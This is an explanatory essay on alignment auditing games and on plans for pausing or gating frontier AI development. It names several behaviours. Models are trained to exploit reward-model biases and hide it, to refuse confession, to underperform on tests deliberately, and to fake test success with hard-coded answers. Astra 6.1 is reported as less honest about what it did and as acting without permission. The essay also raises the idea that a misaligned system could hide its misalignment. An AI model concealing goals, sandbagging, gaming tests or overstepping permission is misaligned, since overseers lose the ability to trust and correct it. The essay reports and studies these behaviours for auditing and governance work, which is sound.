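An auditing game can use a full-sized language model. One team trains the model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. If one gave extra points for compliments, for example, a language model could raise its score by flattering everyone. Three of the four human teams that investigated Anthropic's model found the hidden objective.

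This was encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so the result covers only one flaw. *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists other limits of the format: people can't play again once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and experts are hard to recruit. Access also matters, because in a later game, auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't tell which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests.

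Researchers have since replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start each game with no memory of the last one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, an openly released model with 70 billion parameters. Some were harmless, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, while others were more worrying, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

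The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which it had appeared. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. One method worked better because it directly penalised confessions. Training each of the 14 behaviours in all four combinations produced 56 models.

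The auditor, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. Another AI system judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model, for a total of 896 runs with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
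| Also raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Also messages the model wrote as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Also forced openings to the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Also transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Also changes to the model's activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Trying to make the models honest hurt the agent's performance most, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these.

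Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model wrote programs that faked success by returning the exact answers a test expected. A sparse autoencoder showed activity related to programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On another model, which was biased against AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 run out of 16 to 8. Two of the tools that used a helper model raised them to 15.

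Hubinger argued in 2023 that auditing games evaluate tools rather than people's understanding of a particular model. AuditBench supports him, since an agent can find a behaviour without learning anything about how it works. A gate may still need an auditing game, because builders who can't find a planted flaw have little reason to be confident that the model has no others.

### A gate with a number

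Suppose a developer may start the next stage only if its auditors can find at least 95 per cent of serious flaws. Another team plants a different flaw in each of n models, and the auditors find them all. If their true detection rate is p, and the flaws are independent, the chance of this result is pⁿ. The usual 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

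p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Flaws found | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Auditors who find twenty flaws out of twenty could still be missing one in seven in general. To show that they find at least 95 per cent, they need to find 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if the rules allow one miss. Teams of human experts could hardly play that many auditing games, so a strict gate would probably depend on AI auditors.

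Good auditors can also easily fail the test. A team that finds 99 per cent of flaws on average has only about a 55 per cent chance of finding 59 out of 59. Developers would want to let such a team try again, but then the bound no longer holds. Auditors with a true rate of 86 per cent pass the 20-flaw test about one time in 20, but given ten attempts with new flaws each time, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The rules therefore have to fix the number of attempts beforehand.

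The flaws also have to differ from one another. If auditors solved all 56 AuditBench models, the formula would give a lower bound of about 95 per cent. But the models share 14 behaviours, and if auditors who recognise a behaviour in one model usually recognise it in the others, the number of independent tests is closer to 14. That would lower the bound to about 81 per cent.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. An auditor who reported a long list of faults in every model would rarely miss a real one, but the reports would be useless. A gate should include models with no planted flaw and limit the number of false alarms.

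Auditors can miss serious flaws even when their detection rate is high. If a model has ten serious flaws and they have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they will find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws probably aren't a fair sample of the flaws that matter, though the formula assumes they are. Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour to a finished model through a short period of narrow extra training. Other researchers have found that such training changes only a small part of what a model represents, and that people can often tell from the change what the training was about. A natural flaw may develop gradually during the main training and share neurons with useful abilities.

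People also plant only flaws they can think of. In 2022 few researchers would have planted emergent misalignment, because nobody knew that training on insecure code could cause it. Auditors in a game have two advantages over someone auditing a new model. They know there is something to find, and the judge can compare their guesses with a clear description of it.

Some differences make planted flaws harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while many natural flaws are easy to see once someone asks the right question. But auditors could still do much worse on natural flaws. Suppose they find 95 per cent of flaws of the kinds people plant and 30 per cent of flaws of other kinds, and half of natural flaws are of other kinds. They would then find about 63 per cent of natural flaws, and testing them on more planted flaws would not reveal the gap.

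Developers could get some idea of the gap by revisiting faults discovered after an audit, such as Mythos 5's willingness to attack real systems. They could give the earlier version of the model to new auditors who hadn't heard about the fault and count how often they found it. This would test auditors on natural flaws, but only on those that somebody eventually noticed. Any AI auditors would need training data that ended before the fault became public.

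## In what order, and who would keep to it?

A test of understanding restrains a developer only if the developer waits for the result. Somebody also has to decide what researchers do in the meantime. They could study the present system until it passes the test, study any system below an agreed limit, or use the newest AI to help them understand its successor.

### Three ways to arrange the work

Under strict gates, nobody builds a larger system until the present one has passed. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the hold: the attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that Astra might reach the level of cyber ability the company calls "Critical". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts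 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI used smaller runs to look for evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. It announced the hold on 18 August and restarted the run on 28 August.

Strict gates work only if the smaller system already has the faults that matter in the larger one and the test can find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its existing evaluations had missed, which appeared in July during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and then restored limited access. If the old evaluations had been the gate, the model would have passed. The opposite mistake is to set a test that nobody can pass. ARC still can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, so a rule that required complete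 explanations would stop everything. A company that had agreed only to a delay would soon look for an easier test.

With a capability ceiling, theorists, interpretability researchers and people who build legible networks all work at the same time on any system below an agreed limit, so one unsolved problem doesn't hold up the rest. This approach depends on every system under the ceiling being safe, and on what people learn there remaining true above it. The ceiling also has to stay fixed. Regulators can measure computing power much more easily than capability, but a limit on computing power allows more capable systems whenever someone finds a better algorithm.

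The remaining option is to use each generation's AI to study the next. *The Checklist*, a phased plan written from within Anthropic, describes a period in which AI greatly speeds up research on both capabilities and safety, while people can still loosely follow what it does. This order fails if the AI researchers make mistakes that people can't detect, or if capabilities speed up more than safety does. AI also can't speed up the work that people have to do themselves. If a research programme would take people 20 years and AI can do 90 per cent of it a hundred times faster, the AI finishes its part in about two months, but people still need two years for theirs.

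### What a year's wait costs

Waiting is expensive if competitors don't wait too. A common measure of progress is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, a rival that keeps working for t months multiplies it by:

gain = 2^(t ÷ d)

If a gate takes twelve months and the length of the tasks that rivals' models can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow eightfold before the gate is finished. Their models might start the year able to do tasks that take a person two days and end it able to do tasks that take 16 days.

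A developer that stops while it has a lead loses less. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months. A company that was three months ahead when it stopped would be nine months behind a year later, so its rivals' models could do tasks about 4.8 times as long as its own could. It could catch up faster if its rivals published their methods.

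Repeated gates would delay a developer much more. Suppose it has to spend 12 months at a gate after every tenfold increase in computing power, and each increase takes 20 months, roughly the recent rate. It then makes 20 months of progress in every 32. After eight years it is three years behind rivals that don't pause, and if the four-month doubling in task length somehow continued, their models could do tasks 512 times as long. No company is likely to accept that alone, so the more ambitious proposals depend on governments. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind the others, and the main drawback would be that people get the benefits later.

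### Four plans for buying time

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's staff published in 2024, has three phases. In the first, countries create laws and institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build an international system that can survive rivalry between states. The third is for science, including a "metrology", or science of measurement, of intelligence. This order creates a difficulty, because regulators need a measurable limit in the first phase but wouldn't have the science of measurement until the last. Until then, they would have to use a substitute, such as computing power.

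MIRI's governance team has drafted a rule of that kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Running at half their top speed, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the banned level.

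This limit could also stop some of the research that the staged programmes need. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. If a weight-sparse model of the same ability needs 100 times as many, training it would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 times the limit. Newer training methods would reduce the figure, but Gao's team might still need an exemption to build its sparse models.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised March 2025), would allow more. Aguirre wants to keep what he calls the gates closed only to AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Systems with one or two of these properties, such as AlphaGo, could remain tools, and several could work together under human supervision, much as in Conjecture's plan. The chapter *Engineering the future* argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Biologists would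 use AI to work faster, though cures would take longer to arrive than with a million digital geniuses. Aguirre accepts the delay because people could still have the benefits later, whereas they might lose everything by rushing. This argument is persuasive if the wait eventually ends, but less so for someone who is already ill.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, who gives four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. Development would continue until the mid-2030s and then pause at AI that outperforms the top human experts. Asked why developers couldn't fix problems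 in a few months as they went along, Kokotajlo answered that a misaligned system might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. He also expected that developers would have to stop several times and sometimes restart training with a different design.

| Plan | Research in the interval | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Measuring intelligence, and engineering that is safe by design | Scientific foundations for keeping transformative AI under human control |
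| Scher and colleagues | Work on critical alignment problems | A safe way to develop superintelligence, possibly after decades |
| Aguirre | Formal verification, secure chips and verified software | A guarantee that more powerful AI would be safe and beneficial |
| AI Futures Project | Alignment research, published openly and done largely by AI | A solution to alignment, with no deadline |

The four plans agree more than their different limits suggest, but Kokotajlo disagrees with Scher and colleagues about who should do the research. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. Kokotajlo thinks that a decade of human research alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might finish in a few years. His plan therefore needs systems that Scher and colleagues would forbid. If people can't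 tell whether those systems are honest, the lower limit is safer, but keeping to it could mean waiting decades.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their plan does not yet exist. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Axios' *First look* mentions a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles.

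### What developers have promised

Developers' own policies used to contain something like gates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were not good enough, and that companies might update the policies as they learned more. Anthropic had pledged to pause in such a case, but it dropped the pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. Under that version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

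In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation. In November Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. At the four-month doubling rate, six weeks would let rivals increase their task length by about 27 per cent.

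Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. A wait slows the third way of arranging the work, but it isn't a gate, because it ends on a set date even if nobody has learned anything. Another of his proposals, which is closer to a gate, would legally block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

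OpenAI has published more detailed procedures. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the steps. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are good enough. Someone else looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

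OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without permission. He welcomed the decision and thought the safety-case procedure would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. But the decision stopped only the release, not development, and OpenAI hoped to continue training from the same base model.

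### Whether any gate requires understanding

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold in a series. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the first test would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. None of these thresholds would require developers to understand a system in the way the staged programmes need. A monitor might catch every bad plan that a model writes down, even if nobody knows why the model made those plans or what it would do if it stopped writing them down.

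OpenAI's September guidelines come closer in one respect. They reportedly say that after a serious incident, researchers should run experiments on the training process to find the root cause. This resembles Hubinger's suggestion that developers should have to explain every failure. But the investigation begins only after something has gone wrong, so developers would not have to explain a model that has never visibly failed.

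Aguirre asks for more. He wants a guarantee, by which he means a number for the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. Suppose a company says that its system will ignore the off switch at most once in a million attempts. The company could support that figure with a proof about the code that controls the switch. To support a similar figure for how often the system will try to deceive its users, the company would need to know a great deal about how the system works, or have a theory like the one ARC is looking for. Aguirre's standard does not require explaining everything the system does, and people can already meet it for simple properties.

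### Competitors who don't wait

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ten mentioned financial pressure as a reason for companies to release their most capable research models. One, a startup founder, said that holding a model back is expensive and that the large companies need to raise another $20 billion every year.

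But half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Many thought a model that speeds up AI research would be worth more inside the company than as a product. If they are right, a gate that applies only to releases would miss the models that matter most. OpenAI's reviews and Amodei's proposals both cover internal use, which makes them better than rules that cover only products.

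The usual reply to the competitive objection is that common rules remove the disadvantage. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't tell whether other companies followed comparable standards. Investors may also mind less than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, though this is weak evidence because it covers one day's trading in a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.

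Another worry is that the largest companies will write common rules to suit themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and critics of Amodei's September essay thought tighter regulation could restrict competition.

China is the harder case. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because much of China's progress builds on theirs. Both could be right, since Chinese companies might close the present gap quickly and then find it harder to go further. An American pause would then be less damaging than the factor of eight suggests, but a government that relied on this would be taking a large risk.

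### Counting chips and policing ideas

Enforcing a limit on chips looks feasible. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project with smuggled chips would struggle to keep pace. Scher and colleagues would also use power consumption, supply records, inspections and whistleblowers to find hidden chips.

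Ideas are much harder to control. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after five years a training run at MIRI's limit could achieve what had once taken 32 times as much computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance partly through interviews. One reader of *AI 2040* wanted legal penalties for spreading new discoveries in machine learning, since someone might find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that it is already meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe. Another reader asked what would happen if both governments secretly had such an algorithm, since either could run it without the other's knowledge.

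The AI Futures Project's plan also has to deal with the possibility that the agreement collapses. It allows computing power to keep growing, so developers who resumed the race might have ten or a hundred times as much as when they stopped. The plan would have countries destroy the data centres built since the deal, but a country that had just decided to race would have strong reasons to refuse. A commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms and, in the commenter's view, might often add 15 to 30 years. This would leave less hardware to destroy, but it would give up much of the growth that might persuade governments to sign.

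### Safety research that makes models more capable

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should find and repair training tasks that a model can score well on by cheating. Repairing them removes a reward for bad behaviour, but it probably also makes the model more capable, because the model spends more of its training learning to do the tasks properly. If such work brings a safety method forward by three months and dangerous capabilities forward by four, people have a month less to prepare.

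The effect of a discovery depends on how people organize the research. If computing power is limited, a discovery that halves the computation needed for some ability has the same effect as doubling the limit for that ability. If only some developers respect strict gates, the others can use the discovery at once. If AI does the research, the same assistants can work on both safety and capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. If capabilities advance twice as fast, safety research has to speed up as much to avoid falling further behind.

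One reply is that most of these improvements make money, so companies will look for them anyway and safety researchers add less to the danger than it seems. This is convincing for repairs to training tasks but less so for a new theory of learning, which companies might not have found for years. Researchers can't always tell beforehand which of the two they are working on.

### Who can change the rules

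Anthropic's policy change in February shows how easily a company can weaken a gate it sets for itself. OpenAI's vetoes have a similar weakness, since the people who hold them work for the company that wants the model. Outsiders would also have trouble proving that a company had broken a rule because, as OpenAI acknowledges, interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

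Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough and that governments should make the requirements mandatory. Legislators can still weaken a law, but they usually have to do it in public. Field and colleagues found their interviewees split over whether regulators should set "red lines", while almost all favoured more transparency. Transparency can't stop a company from moving to the next stage, but outside researchers can object sooner if they can read a safety case and see that the company has lowered its standard.

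Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War even while their governments distrusted and spied on each other. He doesn't expect a treaty that each country signs and then carries out on its own. The wartime alliance lasted about four years and ended soon after the enemy surrendered. An agreement on AI would have to last at least twice as long, and officials might never get a clear sign that it was safe to end it.
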